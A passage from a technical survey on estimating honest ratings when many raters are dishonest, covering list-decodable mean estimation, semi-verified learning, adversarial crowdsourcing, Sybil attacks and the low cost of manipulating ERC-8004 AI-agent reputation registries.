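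This is a weak guarantee on a five-star scale. An operator could ignore the ratings and list 1.67, 3 and 4.33, and at least one of these would be within 0.67 stars of any possible score. The intervals improve on that only if w is below 0.44, which with whole-star ratings requires all honest raters to give the same rating.

A list of two scores would not be enough. If the 30 honest buyers give five stars, a coalition of 70 can post 30 threes and 30 ones, with ten ratings left over. Any of the three groups could be the honest one, so two scores would leave out a possible answer. With an honest share of 10%, the coalition can build nine false groups of the same size as the honest one. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, make the same point about normal distributions whose means are far apart, and conclude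 that the best possible list length is of order 1/α, where α is the honest share.

The number of possible scores also matters. On a five-star scale, once the honest share falls to 20%, a dishonest coalition can make each star value receive a fifth of the ratings, so the list contains every possible score. A list for a single item is therefore informative only when the honest share is above 20%.

In the running example, the honest raters do not agree closely. If a coalition adds 233 ratings to the 100 honest ones, the honest share is 30%, and the coalition can even out the totals so that each star value has about 67 ratings. The honest group could then be 67 ones and 33 twos, with a mean of 1.33, or 67 fives and 33 fours, with a mean of 4.67. The operator can rule out only honest means below 1.33 or above 4.67.

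### Why a short list exists for many items

Lists of candidate scores are much more informative when each rater has scored many items. An operator who ignored the ratings would need 3¹⁰⁰ candidates, each with a score for all 100 items, to be sure that one was within 0.67 stars on every item.

Charikar and colleagues give a short proof that a few candidate scores are enough. They call a group of raters stable if it contains at least a share α of all raters and if every part of it that contains at least α²/2 of all raters has a mean within η of the group's mean. With 1,000 raters and α = 0.3, a stable group has at least 300 members, and the condition on means applies to every part with at least 45 members.

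1. Collect stable groups one at a time. Accept a new group only if it shares at most 45 raters with each group already collected.
2. Five such groups would cover at least 5 × 300 − 10 × 45 = 1,050 raters, which is more than there are. The collection therefore stops at four groups or fewer. For any α, it stops at 2/α or fewer.
3. If the honest group is stable, it is either in the collection or shares more than 45 raters with a group that is.
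4. Those shared raters are a large part of both groups, so their mean is within η of both group means. The collected group's mean is then within 2η of the honest mean.

The size of η depends on how much honest raters vary. If the variance of their records is at most σ² in every direction, the mean of any 15% of them (45 out of 300) is within 2.4σ of the mean of all of them. One candidate is then within 4.8σ of the honest mean. As the honest share α shrinks, the error grows like σ/√α.

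This is a total error over all items. In the running example (σ = 1.18 stars), it is 5.6 stars, which is wider than the rating scale, so it is uninformative for a single item. Spread evenly over 100 items, it is about 0.56 stars each. But the guarantee does not ensure an even spread, so a coalition may be able to concentrate the error on the item it cares about.

### The algorithm

Searching through every possible group of raters would take exponential time. Charikar and colleagues' fast algorithm avoids this by solving a series of convex optimisation problems, in which any local minimum is also a global minimum.

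1. Give each rater a separate estimate of the items' scores. Choose the estimates that minimise the total squared distance between raters' estimates and their ratings, plus a penalty on the size of an ellipse that must contain all the estimates.
2. If the ellipse is small enough, go to step 4. Otherwise, test which raters are stretching it. Replace each rater's estimate with the best-fitting average of the estimates of at least αn/2 raters, where n is the number of raters, and measure how much worse it fits that rater's ratings.
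3. Lower each rater's weight in proportion to the loss of fit, which removes the worst rater entirely, and return to step 1.
4. Group the estimates into clusters and run the procedure again within each cluster, halving the search radius each time. When the radius is small enough, list the centre of every cluster that holds nearly a share α of the raters.

The coalition can affect an honest rater's estimate only by changing the ellipse. Stretching it far requires unusual records that few other raters' estimates fit well. Honest raters have many others like them, so they lose little weight in the test. When the ellipse is too large, honest raters lose weight at most half as fast as raters overall, so at least half of their weight remains at the end. Coalition members can avoid removal by forming a large group with similar records, but that group then becomes a separate cluster with its own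 place on the list.

The clustering step could split the honest group in two, so the algorithm partitions the raters at random many times and keeps the estimates on which most partitions agree. Each partition leaves the honest group together with probability 7/8.

With at least about d/α raters for d items, the list has on the order of 1/α entries, and one of them has a total error of order

σ√(log(2/α)/α).

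The operator can shorten the list by accepting a larger error. Let x be the share of honest raters whose estimates may end up far from the true scores, where x is at most 1/2. The list then has at most 1/((1 − x)α) entries, and the error bound grows like 1/x as x shrinks. With α = 0.3, the list has at most six entries at x = 1/2 and at most three when x is below 1/6. If α is at least 0.51, one entry is enough.

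### Lower bounds and normal data

No amount of data removes the error entirely. Charikar and colleagues show this with a coalition whose ratings, combined with the honest ones, follow a single normal distribution with standard deviation σ on every item. If 30% of the raters are honest, their mean could be 0.8σ from the centre in any direction, and if 1% are honest, it could be 1.9σ away. With k items there are at least 2ᵏ well-separated places for the honest mean, so any list of 2ᵏ⁻¹ candidates misses it by at least a quarter of its distance from the centre, with probability at least one half. With 20 items and 1% of raters honest, even a list of 524,288 candidates has an error of about 0.5σ or more at least half the time.

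That left a large gap between the upper bound, with its factor of 1/√α, and the lower bound, with its factor of √(log(1/α)). Diakonikolas and colleagues closed it by showing that each rate is the best possible under a different assumption. If the operator knows only that the honest variance is at most σ² in every direction, the unavoidable error is of order σ/√α for any list whose length depends only on α. If honest ratings are normally distributed, the unavoidable error is of order σ√(log(1/α)) for lists whose length is at most a fixed power of 1/α. Ignoring constants, the rates compare as follows.

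| Honest share | List length, 1/α | Error with bounded variance | Error with normal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 1.8σ | 1.1σ |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2σ | 1.5σ |
| 1% | 100 | 10σ | 2.1σ |

Reaching the better rate for normal data is difficult because a small honest group has a limited effect on the variance. If 1% of raters are honest and their mean is 10σ from the coalition's, they add only 0.01 × 0.99 × (10σ)², or about σ², to the variance along the line between the two means. The average fourth power of the distance from the overall mean along that line is much more sensitive, rising from 3σ⁴, the value for a normal distribution, to about 100σ⁴.

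Diakonikolas and colleagues look for polynomials of the ratings that vary more than they should. If a share α of the raters is honest, polynomials of degree s give an error of order σα^(−1/(2s)), apart from logarithmic factors. At an honest share of 1%, going from degree 1 to degree 2 lowers this from 10σ to 3.2σ. However, the number of raters needed and the running time grow roughly as the number of items to the power s. They also prove that statistical query algorithms cannot avoid a trade-off of this kind.

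The filter, which removes raters who are far from the centre in a suspicious direction, has to change when honest raters are a minority, because most raters near the centre may then be dishonest. A "multifilter" splits the raters into several groups, which may overlap, and ensures that at least one group has a substantially larger share of honest raters than the group that was split. It then continues with every group, and the means of the final groups form the list of candidate scores.

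All of these results rely on a group of raters whose entire records are honest. Cheraghchi and colleagues study a case with no such group, in which random errors can affect any entry of any record and the learner must infer a yes-or-no rule from the records. For rules such as "most of these attributes are present", they prove that the length of any adequate list of candidate rules must grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Learning such a rule differs from averaging ratings, but the result suggests caution in applying the earlier bounds to a site where nearly everyone lies about a few items.

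### Faster algorithms and longer lists

Since 2020, researchers have made these algorithms much faster. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) aimed for a practical method that assumes only bounded covariance, and *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) brought the running time close to the time needed to read the data. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives crowdsourcing in which most respondents are unreliable or malicious as an application.

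A longer list can be more accurate. For a single item, a crude way to make a longer list is to average the ratings of small random groups of raters. If 30% of raters are honest, a random group of four is entirely honest about once in 123 draws, and the average of four honest ratings is typically within about σ/2 of the honest mean. The operator could therefore draw several hundred groups and list all the averages. *First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise* (2024) gives an algorithm that reaches an error of ησ with a list of about (1/α)^(2/η²) entries, in time proportional to the number of items. It also states that the list must grow exponentially in 1/η.

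Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, find the best trade-off when honest ratings are normal, with the same known variance σ² on every item, and opinions of different items are unrelated. To guarantee an error of ησ, the list needs

exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/η²))

entries, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The length does not depend on the number of items. Before this result, nobody had shown that such a list could exist at all.

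The proof assigns each candidate mean the region of possible records where its normal density exceeds every other candidate's. Let qᵢ be the probability that an honest record falls in candidate i's region if that candidate is the true mean. Since honest records would make up a share α of the data, the region must contain at least a share αqᵢ of all records. The regions do not overlap, so the qᵢ sum to at most 1/α. When candidates are far apart, each qᵢ is at least one half, which allows at most 2/α candidates. When they are close together, each qᵢ is smaller, but Chen and colleagues use the geometry of normal distributions to show that the sum still exceeds 1/α once the list is too long.

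The list size given by the formula grows very quickly as η shrinks. If the constant in the exponent is 1 and α = 0.3, the list needs about four entries for an error of σ, 330 for σ/2, and 10⁶³ for σ/10. Chen and colleagues emphasise that their algorithm can reach an error of 0.01 in polynomial time when α is a fixed constant. Under the same assumptions, the list would then have about 10⁶³⁰⁰ entries, so the result matters more for theory than for working sites. For a single item, a grid of a few dozen scores around the three rough candidates would reduce the error to about σ/10.

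### What a list is worth

A coalition can keep a false score on an operator's list of candidates by giving it enough ratings to meet the operator's threshold, but each false score needs its own set of ratings. With α = 0.3 and 100 ratings, the threshold is 30 ratings, so 70 dishonest raters can keep at most two false scores on the list. With the honest score, that makes a list of three, which on a percentage scale excludes 98 of the 101 whole-number scores.

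If the dishonest raters do not coordinate, the list may contain just one score. Suppose the 30 honest buyers give five stars and the other 70 ratings are spread evenly, with 14 on each value. Five stars then has 44 ratings and every other value has 14, so the operator can publish a 5 even though most raters are dishonest.

If the dishonest raters coordinate, the list doesn't show which entry is true. The largest group may well be theirs, so group size doesn't help identify the true score. If the list is 1, 3 and 5 and the operator has to publish one score, the safest choice is 3, which may be off by two stars, no better than giving every item a 3. Picking an entry at random is right a third of the time. To do better, the operator needs other evidence, such as a few verified ratings.

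Sometimes there is no need to choose one score from the list. A buyer who wants a kettle with at least 3.5 stars can go ahead if every score on the list meets that threshold, although a coalition can block the purchase by keeping one low score on the list. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) describes a method that learns to recognise a category from positive examples only, such as confirmed patients, with the help of data from a reference population. The operator does not need to know which reference population is suitable, as long as a short list of candidates includes one that is.

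A list can also be a fairer summary than a single score when honest people disagree. For the polarised book, an operator who assumes an honest share of 40% would list 5 and 1, which describes its readers better than a mean near 3. These algorithms are also useful for separating mixed populations, since any group with a share of at least α could be the honest one. But Charikar and colleagues point out that a coalition can place a false group very close to a real one, and the operator then has to merge the two or risk splitting the real group.

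The operator also has to choose α, the assumed share of honest raters. If α is too low, the true score stays on the list, but the list gets longer. On a percentage scale, assuming 10% would let the same 70 dishonest raters keep seven false scores on the list instead of two. If α is too high, the list can omit the true score. If the operator assumes 40% and only 30 of 100 raters are honest, the honest group falls below the threshold, and the list may contain only the coalition's score.

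## Choosing the right answer with a few verified ratings

When honest raters are a minority, the operator may have several candidate scores and be unable to tell from the ratings which one is true. A few ratings known to be honest can identify it. In the kettle example, the candidates were 1, 3 and 5 stars, and honest buyers all gave the same rating, so a single verified rating identifies the true score even if 70 of the 100 other ratings are false.

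Charikar and colleagues call this setting the semi-verified model. The operator has n untrusted records, of which an unknown share α come from honest raters and the rest can be anything. The operator also has k verified records known to come from the same honest population. The name echoes semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

### From a list to one answer and back

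Charikar and colleagues point out that a method for either model yields a method for the other. The operator needs on the order of log m verified records to choose among m candidates. To compare two of them, it projects the verified records onto the line that joins the two candidates, averages the results, and keeps the candidate nearer the average. With k verified records, the average is off by about σ/√k along that line, however many items the records cover. A longer list adds comparisons that could go wrong by chance, but going from 10 candidates to 100 only doubles the number of verified records needed.

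The untrusted records still matter when there are many items. If 16 verified raters each scored 10,000 items and the operator used only their ratings, the total error would be about 25σ. If the operator instead used the same raters to choose from a list, the error in each comparison would be only σ/4. For a single item, the untrusted records add little, because the average of 16 verified ratings is already within about σ/4 of the honest mean.

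The opposite conversion extends the crude method of averaging small random groups of raters. If a method needs k verified records, an operator who has none can run it on many random groups of k untrusted records and list all the answers. With on the order of (1/α)^k groups, at least one should be entirely honest.

This also means that if every adequate list has at least L entries, the operator needs at least about log L/log(1/α) verified records. With many items, normally distributed ratings and an honest share of 30%, getting the error down to σ/2 took a list of about 330 entries, ignoring constants, so the minimum is about five verified raters.

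Verified records can't make the answer more accurate than the best candidate on the list. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the error in typical semi-verified results depends on α and does not shrink as the operator adds clean samples. Chen and colleagues, who worked out how long a highly accurate list must be, attribute this to the inaccuracy of earlier lists. When they wrote, the best possible rate for combining clean and untrusted data was still unknown. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) estimates the mean directly from both kinds of data, on the grounds that making a list first is complicated and wastes samples.

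The operator may have to find its verified records by checking untrusted ones. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) studies an operator who chooses which records to check. If a share α of the records is honest, the operator has to check about k/α records to obtain k honest ones. When 30% are honest, obtaining ten takes about 33 checks.

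### Adversarial crowdsourcing

The operator can also judge a few items itself instead of verifying raters. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, use such judgments to find the best items in a large catalogue when each rater sees only a small part of it. One application is peer grading in an online course, where students may collude to raise their marks.

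Suppose n raters evaluate m items whose quality lies between 0 and 1. At least αn raters are reliable, meaning their ratings match the operator's on average and their errors are independent. The others may collude and may know how the reliable raters behave. The operator wants to find the best βm items, such as the best tenth.

1. Assign each rater to each item at random with probability k/m. Drop the excess if a rater receives more than 2k items or an item receives more than 2k raters.
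2. Put the ratings in a table A with a row for each rater and a 0 for each missing rating. From A, compute a second table M that estimates which items each rater would place in the top share β.
3. Once all the ratings are in, judge about k₀ randomly chosen items. Score each row of M by multiplying the operator's rating of each judged item by that item's entry in the row, and adding up the results.
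4. Average the αn rows with the highest scores, which gives each item a number between 0 and 1.
5. Round these numbers to obtain a definite set of at most βm items.

The second step solves a convex optimisation problem:

maximise Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼMᵢⱼ

subject to 0 ≤ Mᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every entry, Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ ≤ βm for every rater i, and ‖M‖∗ ≤ (2/(αη))√(αβnm).

The last constraint limits the nuclear norm, which is small when a few patterns explain the table. Reliable raters agree about which items are best, so their rows in an ideal M would be identical, forming a single pattern. Two raters rarely rate the same items, so the operator has to find this pattern from the whole table.

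The rounding in step 5 keeps each item with a probability equal to its number. Suppose the operator wants two items, and three candidates have the numbers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The operator lays segments of these lengths end to end on a line of length 2, draws a random point u between 0 and 1, and keeps the items whose segments contain u and u + 1. If u is 0.7, it keeps the first and third items. The operator then checks the set against a second batch of its own ratings and draws again if the set scores much worse than the average from step 4.

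### What each part prevents

Random assignment stops the coalition from sending all its members to one item. It also means roughly a fraction α of each item's ratings come from reliable raters, which isn't guaranteed when people choose what to rate.

The limit on each row's sum prevents a spammer from gaining influence by praising too many items. Steinhardt and colleagues consider a version without this limit, in which the operator looks for every item with a quality above one half. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the coalition can split into groups that each contain 9% of all raters. Each group gives top marks to a random half of the catalogue and the lowest marks to the rest, while honest raters praise only a tenth of the items. Per unit of nuclear norm, each false group adds 22% more to the sum being maximised than the whole honest group does, so the solution includes the false groups first.

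Without the nuclear norm limit, M would reproduce each rater's few noisy ratings. The limit forces rows to share patterns, so the ratings of people with similar opinions help estimate each other's missing ratings. It is also the only constraint that links different rows, so the coalition can affect the rows of reliable raters only through it. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that this effect is small by using Lagrangian duality, which replaces the limit with a penalty proportional to the nuclear norm.

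The limit can't be too tight, though. Honest raters' rows have a nuclear norm of √(αβnm), and a coalition can build other patterns that look just like the honest one. If M could hold only one pattern, that pattern might be false, so the operator has to allow at least 1/α times the honest norm. The actual limit is 2/η times that minimum, and Steinhardt and colleagues don't know whether the extra factor is necessary or a weakness of their proof.

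At this stage M may contain several plausible patterns, and the operator can identify the honest one only by using their own ratings. With α = 0.3, the coalition can form two groups that rate exactly as the reliable raters do, but with the items shuffled. Each of the three groups then gives high ratings to a different tenth of the catalogue, with the same consistency. Nothing in the raters' scores distinguishes the groups, so the operator's own judgement is necessary when α is below one half.

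The operator rates last because, if coalition members knew in advance which items it would check, they could rate those accurately and lie about the others.

Averaging αn rows also keeps the operator's work from growing with the number of raters. Among a million rows, a few bad ones will match the operator's ratings by luck, so if the operator chose the single best row, its workload in the proof would grow with log n. Averaging αn rows replaces the log n term with log(1/α).

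### How many ratings it takes

For equal numbers of raters and items, Steinhardt and colleagues' Theorem 1 guarantees, with probability at least 99%, that the average quality of the chosen items is at most η below that of the true best βn. The number of ratings per rater must be at least a constant times

1/(βα³η⁴),

and the operator's own ratings must number at least a constant times

log(1/(αβη))/(βη²).

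Neither number grows with the number of raters. If items outnumber raters, the number of ratings each rater must give grows in proportion to m/n, since every item needs some ratings.

To tell apart two sets of items whose average quality differs by η, the operator needs about 1/η² ratings within each set. A random item falls in a given set with probability β, so the operator needs about 1/(βη²) ratings overall. With η = 0.2 and β = 0.1, that is 25 ratings within each candidate set and 250 in total.

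The table gives the number of ratings without constants and logarithms.

| Honest share α | Share of items sought β | Tolerance η | Ratings per rater | Operator's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.2 | 230,000 | 250 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.4 | 14,000 | 63 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.2 | 46,000 | 50 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.2 | 29,000 | 250 |

The tolerance in the first row is a lenient 0.8 stars on a five-star scale. At one item a minute, the operator's 250 ratings take just over four hours. Including the logarithm raises them to about 1,300, or nearly three eight-hour days. But each rater has to evaluate 230,000 items, which would take about 480 eight-hour days at the same rate, and the theorem does not help a site with fewer items than that. Halving the tolerance multiplies the raters' work by 16 and the operator's by four.

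The theorem is therefore not a practical method for a working site. The proof may overstate how many ratings each rater must give, since Steinhardt and colleagues think that their figure is probably not optimal. They suggest that a tight result might have the order log(1/α)/(min(α, β)η²), which is only about 300 ratings per rater in the same example, but this is unproven. The number of ratings needed from the operator is better established, because when α is at most β, any method needs at least on the order of 1/(βη²) of them. An operator that can group raters by some other means could still use a random audit of a few hundred items to choose among the groups.

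A more general theorem allows reliable raters to be harsher or more lenient than the operator, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order. Its error bound is (L + 1)η plus a term for small disagreements, where L measures how weakly their ratings respond to real differences in quality. L is 1 for raters who match the operator on average and 5 for raters who match its yes-or-no judgements only 60% of the time, which makes the bound three times as large. To compensate, η has to be a third as large, which takes 81 times as many ratings from each rater and nine times as many from the operator.

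The method returns a set of good items, not a score for each. To recover approximate scores, Steinhardt and colleagues suggest dividing the items into quantiles and having the operator rate a few in each. The guarantee covers only the average quality of the set. If the operator selects 1,000 items with a tolerance of 0.2, up to 200 could be worthless, so a seller who only wants to promote one bad product may succeed.

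### A very small honest minority

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show that the honest share can be far smaller if there are enough raters. Each rater gives yes-or-no ratings to r randomly chosen items out of n, and honest raters make independent errors with probability p. The operator learns the true answers for a random set of items whose size does not depend on n. It can then recover all but a small share η of the answers whenever

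α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If each rater scores ten items and honest raters never err, the share of honest raters only has to exceed 1/1,024. If honest raters err 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about 1/357, and at 20% it rises to about 1/110.

For r = 2 and no errors, the threshold is one quarter. Suppose a kettle and a toaster are both good, and a quarter of the raters who scored both are honest. The coalition can divide itself equally among the other three combinations of answers, so each of the four combinations has 25% of the reports and the data don't show which one is true. If 30% of the raters are honest, the true combination has at least 30% of the reports. At least one of the other three must then have less than 25%, so the operator can rule it out.

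Each exclusion links two answers. If "kettle good, toaster bad" is impossible, then a good kettle implies a good toaster. For any item, one of the two answers determines the answers for at least half of the other items. Meister and Valiant call this the "optimistic" value and first assume that every item has the opposite, "pessimistic" value. The operator checks this guess on a few verified items. If the guess is right on all of them, it is probably right on nearly all items. If it is wrong on one, that item has its optimistic value, which determines at least half of the remaining answers. The operator repeats the process until few items remain. For larger r, the method reduces restrictions on groups of r items to restrictions on groups of r − 1, then repeats this down to single items.

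A method based on low-rank tables is unlikely to match this threshold. A table with at most r ratings in each row always fits some table of rank r exactly, so such a method could separate at most about r groups of raters. With ten ratings per rater, it would probably fail if fewer than a tenth of the raters were honest.

The number of raters needed is of order n^r. For 1,000 items and two ratings each, that is about a million raters, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 100 items and ten ratings each, it is 10²⁰. The fast algorithm also needs many verified answers. Their number grows like 2^(2r)/η, which is about ten million for r = 10 and η = 0.1. Meister and Valiant prove that a few hundred could be enough in this case, again ignoring constants, but the method that achieves this seems to need a running time of at least n^r.

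Even then, the operator can't expect to get every answer right. The coalition may be able to make the data consistent with any set of up to r − 1 bad items, and the operator would have to verify nearly the whole catalogue to find them.

The main application Meister and Valiant have in mind is market research. A company with a large survey that doesn't record who is a student could ask a few students about randomly chosen products, then use their answers and the survey to recover students' opinions of the whole range. The other customers count as the coalition, although they are honest. Meister and Valiant leave open whether one method could combine their low threshold with a number of raters that grows only in proportion to the number of items, as in Steinhardt and colleagues' result.

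### Testing raters with expert answers

Other work needs fewer ratings because it assumes that the right answers follow a rule that a program can learn from each item's features. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a share α of workers are always right. Its algorithm learns the rule with at most 2/α answers from an expert, or six when α is 30%. When α is 40%, one answer is enough. Each worker labels only on the order of 1/α examples.

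Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, extend this to honest workers who err with probability at most p on any item. At most a share 1 − (1 − p)α of the workers can give a wrong answer, so any answer with more support than that must be right. When no answer exceeds that share, the algorithm can ask the expert and remove the workers who were wrong.

For example, suppose that 30% of workers are honest and never err. If at most 70% agree on an item, at least 30% of the pool must be wrong, whichever answer is true. Removing the workers who were wrong raises the honest share to at least 43%, and a second test raises it to at least 75%. The dishonest workers can avoid these tests only by giving the right answer, which does no harm.

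The method works even when 80% of workers are dishonest, and the number of expert answers it needs does not grow with the size of the task. But the proof requires p, the honest workers' error rate on any item, to be below α/16, which is 1.25% when the honest share α is 20%. That limit could suit factual questions, but not restaurant reviews, where honest diners disagree much more often. It may be too strict even for factual questions, since Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg).

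### Trusting the verifier and assigning the items

All these methods depend on the verified ratings being honest. If the operator's staff judge the items, a coalition that bribes them can get its own pattern chosen, however many honest customers there are. Random selection, secrecy and the use of several independent judges make this harder.

Verified ratings also have to represent the opinion the operator wants to measure. In Steinhardt and colleagues' model, the operator's own ratings define quality, so if its staff dislike a style that many customers enjoy, the method will favour raters who share the staff's taste. For matters of taste, a random sample of confirmed customers may be a better source, although it could include the seller's friends if they buy the product.

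Raters may be honest about some items and dishonest about others. In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) give each rater a separate trust level for each kind of situation. Their algorithm weights each rater's feedback by these levels and updates them only when an occasional audit shows whether the chosen action was good. In simulations with 80% of raters dishonest, it found the right answers. Methods based on the mean or median failed, and the median did worse than the naive baseline.

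The audits have to cover the situations in which people lie. If an operator audits 5% of cases at random and a coalition lies in only 1% of them, about one case in 2,000 will be both audited and lied about. An operator that suspects lying about a particular type of product should therefore audit that type more often.

The operator must also control who rates what. Steinhardt and colleagues assign items at random, and Zeng and Shen assume that the operator chooses the examples. Such control is realistic for paid labelling, peer grading and panels of software agents, but not for an ordinary review site, where a coalition can concentrate on one obscure item. A review site could ask randomly chosen buyers to review particular purchases and calculate scores from those reviews alone. Coalition members could then affect the scores of only the items they were asked about, but they might answer every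 request while honest buyers ignored theirs.

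## Why a tolerated fraction fails when identities are cheap

The three positions described so far all assume that honest raters make up a minimum share of raters. Someone who can open as many accounts as they like can choose the dishonest share. The theorems remain true, but the operator then has no reason to believe that their conditions hold.

The fourth position therefore starts with the identities behind the ratings. In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities, and the damage it can do depends on how much money or effort each one takes to obtain.

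### Douceur's argument

The standard argument comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which considers a network whose members know one another only through messages. A member has three ways to check whether two identities belong to different parties: it can ask a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or rely on other identities it has already accepted. Douceur concludes that only the authority works in a large network.

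An operator can test directly whether identities are separate by setting a task that one party could not do twice at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. However, this measures resources, so an attacker with 500 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 500 identities. Making the puzzle harder would shut out the weakest honest members first. The operator also has to test everyone simultaneously, because otherwise an attacker could use the same computer to pass under one name after another.

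Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers has similar problems. If the operator admits anyone whom ten members vouch for, ten dishonest members can admit any number of invented identities. Even a single attacker with minimal resources can gain multiple identities if honest members run their tests at different times. It can pass the tests of ten members under one name, then those of another ten under a second name. With 1,000 honest members, it can gain 100 identities this way.

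Douceur notes that a system that tolerates a share φ of dishonest identities can tolerate only a share φ/g of dishonest parties if each can present g identities. This is approximate. For the median, the exact limit is one dishonest party in g + 1. For example, if ten honest people and one attacker with ten accounts rate an item, half of the 20 ratings are false.

Some systems depend on an authority without their designers noticing. Douceur describes a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates those addresses to limit fake identities. A proposed change to the addressing system would have removed much of that protection. A review site that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies in the same way, and its protection weakens if numbers become cheaper.

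### Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result

An operator might try to solve the problem by giving more weight to raters whom other raters trust. But Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof. A reputation function takes a graph of who trusts whom and gives each account a value. It is symmetric if the values depend only on the pattern of trust, not on the accounts' labels. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by their links, is symmetric.

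Suppose an honest account, Ann, has a better reputation than the attacker. The attacker invents a copy of every account in the graph and gives the copies the same pattern of trust among themselves. The real and invented halves are now identical, so a symmetric function must give the false Ann the same value as the real one. The attacker now controls an account with Ann's reputation, although no honest account trusts any of the copies.

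Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem: symmetric functions fail even if the attacker can add only one account. He also describes asymmetric functions that do better. In the max-flow method, the operator chooses a trusted account and measures how much trust can flow from it to every other account, with each link carrying no more than its stated amount. Invented accounts do not increase the attacker's total, because any trust that reaches them must first pass through links from honest accounts to the attacker. Under this method an attacker can't raise its own value, though it may still improve its rank. PathRank, another path-based method, prevents attackers from doing either.

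The theorem concerns the reputations of accounts, so it doesn't directly rule out a Sybil-proof score for an item. The target rule, for example, treats all accounts alike and still resists duplicate votes. But the theorem means that an operator who wants to weight raters by reputation needs some trust from outside the ratings, such as from accounts the operator already knows.

Several defences use a social graph. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes SybilGuard and SybilRank, which spread trust from known honest accounts by short random walks. They rely on honest users being well connected to one another and having few links to false accounts. Attacks at the edge of the network, where honest users have few connections, defeat some methods of this kind.

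### From fractions to prices

If an attacker can buy identities, the operator needs to know what an attack costs. Let n be the number of honest ratings and c the price of one false rating. Reaching a dishonest share ε takes εn/(1 − ε) added ratings, so pushing an aggregate to its breakdown point costs

cnε/(1 − ε).

For the median this is about cn, and for a mean that trims 20% at each end it is cn/4.

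Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured c on public blockchains, where the main expense is a transaction fee. The median fee for posting a rating was 0.27 US cents on the Base blockchain and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. On Base, posting 20 false ratings against 20 honest ones costs 5.4 cents, and a 21st, which gives complete control of the median, brings the total to 5.7 cents. Breaking the 20% trimmed mean takes six false ratings and costs 1.6 cents. These totals exclude the small initial transfer that each new account needs. The median costs more than three times as much to break as the trimmed mean, but neither price is likely to deter an attacker.

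For the mean, the attacker chooses a target score. If n ratings have mean m and the attacker adds k ratings at the top of the scale, v, the new mean is (nm + kv)/(n + k). Setting this equal to the target τ gives

k = n(τ − m)/(v − τ),

rounded up. Lowering a score works the same way from the bottom of the scale. The table prices attacks on the running example, whose mean is 3.9 and median 4.

| Attacker's goal | False ratings | Cost on Base | Cost on Ethereum |
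|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the mean to 4.2 | 38 | $0.10 | $2.09 |
| Raise the mean to 4.5 | 120 | $0.32 | $6.60 |
| Raise the mean to 4.9 | 1,000 | $2.70 | $55.00 |
| Raise the median to 5 | 21 | $0.06 | $1.16 |
| Control the median completely | 101 | $0.27 | $5.56 |

All of these costs grow in proportion to n, the number of honest ratings, so popular items are better protected. For control of the median to be unprofitable, a false rating must cost more than the attacker's gain divided by n. If a better score is worth $500 to a seller and the item has 100 honest ratings, each false rating must cost more than about $5.

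An attacker can also pay to defeat methods that tolerate a dishonest majority. Against 100 honest raters who each score ten items, an attacker needs 102,300 accounts to bring the honest share down to Meister and Valiant's threshold of 1/1,024. With ten ratings per account at Base's fee, those accounts cost about $2,800.

Economists include the cost of identities in the definition of a safe rule. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) defines a mechanism as Sybil-proof if nobody has an incentive to act through several identities, given that identities are free or have a linear cost. A rule that is Sybil-proof at one price can therefore fail at a lower one.

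### A public registry of ratings for AI agents

The blockchain fees come from ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents, which are programs that can find services and pay for them without supervision. An agent looking for a supplier can check what others have reported about each candidate. Anyone with a blockchain account may rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators, who can get round the ban by rating from a new account.

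Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the registries' launch in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May 2026. By then 173,473 agents had registered, and 34,461 of them had received a total of 155,300 ratings from fewer than 4,000 reviewers.

The registry can return the plain mean of an agent's ratings, and a rating can be any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. The mean's breakdown point is therefore effectively zero. To change the mean from m to τ, the attacker posts one rating of

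(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

Limiting ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 prevents this but leaves most agents exposed, because they have so few ratings. Xiong and colleagues calculated how many ratings of 100 it would take to lift an agent's mean to 90. For the median agent on each blockchain, one was enough, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed at most five. Replacing the mean with the median would help little. The average rated agent on Base has 4.3 ratings, so an attacker could completely control its median for less than two cents.

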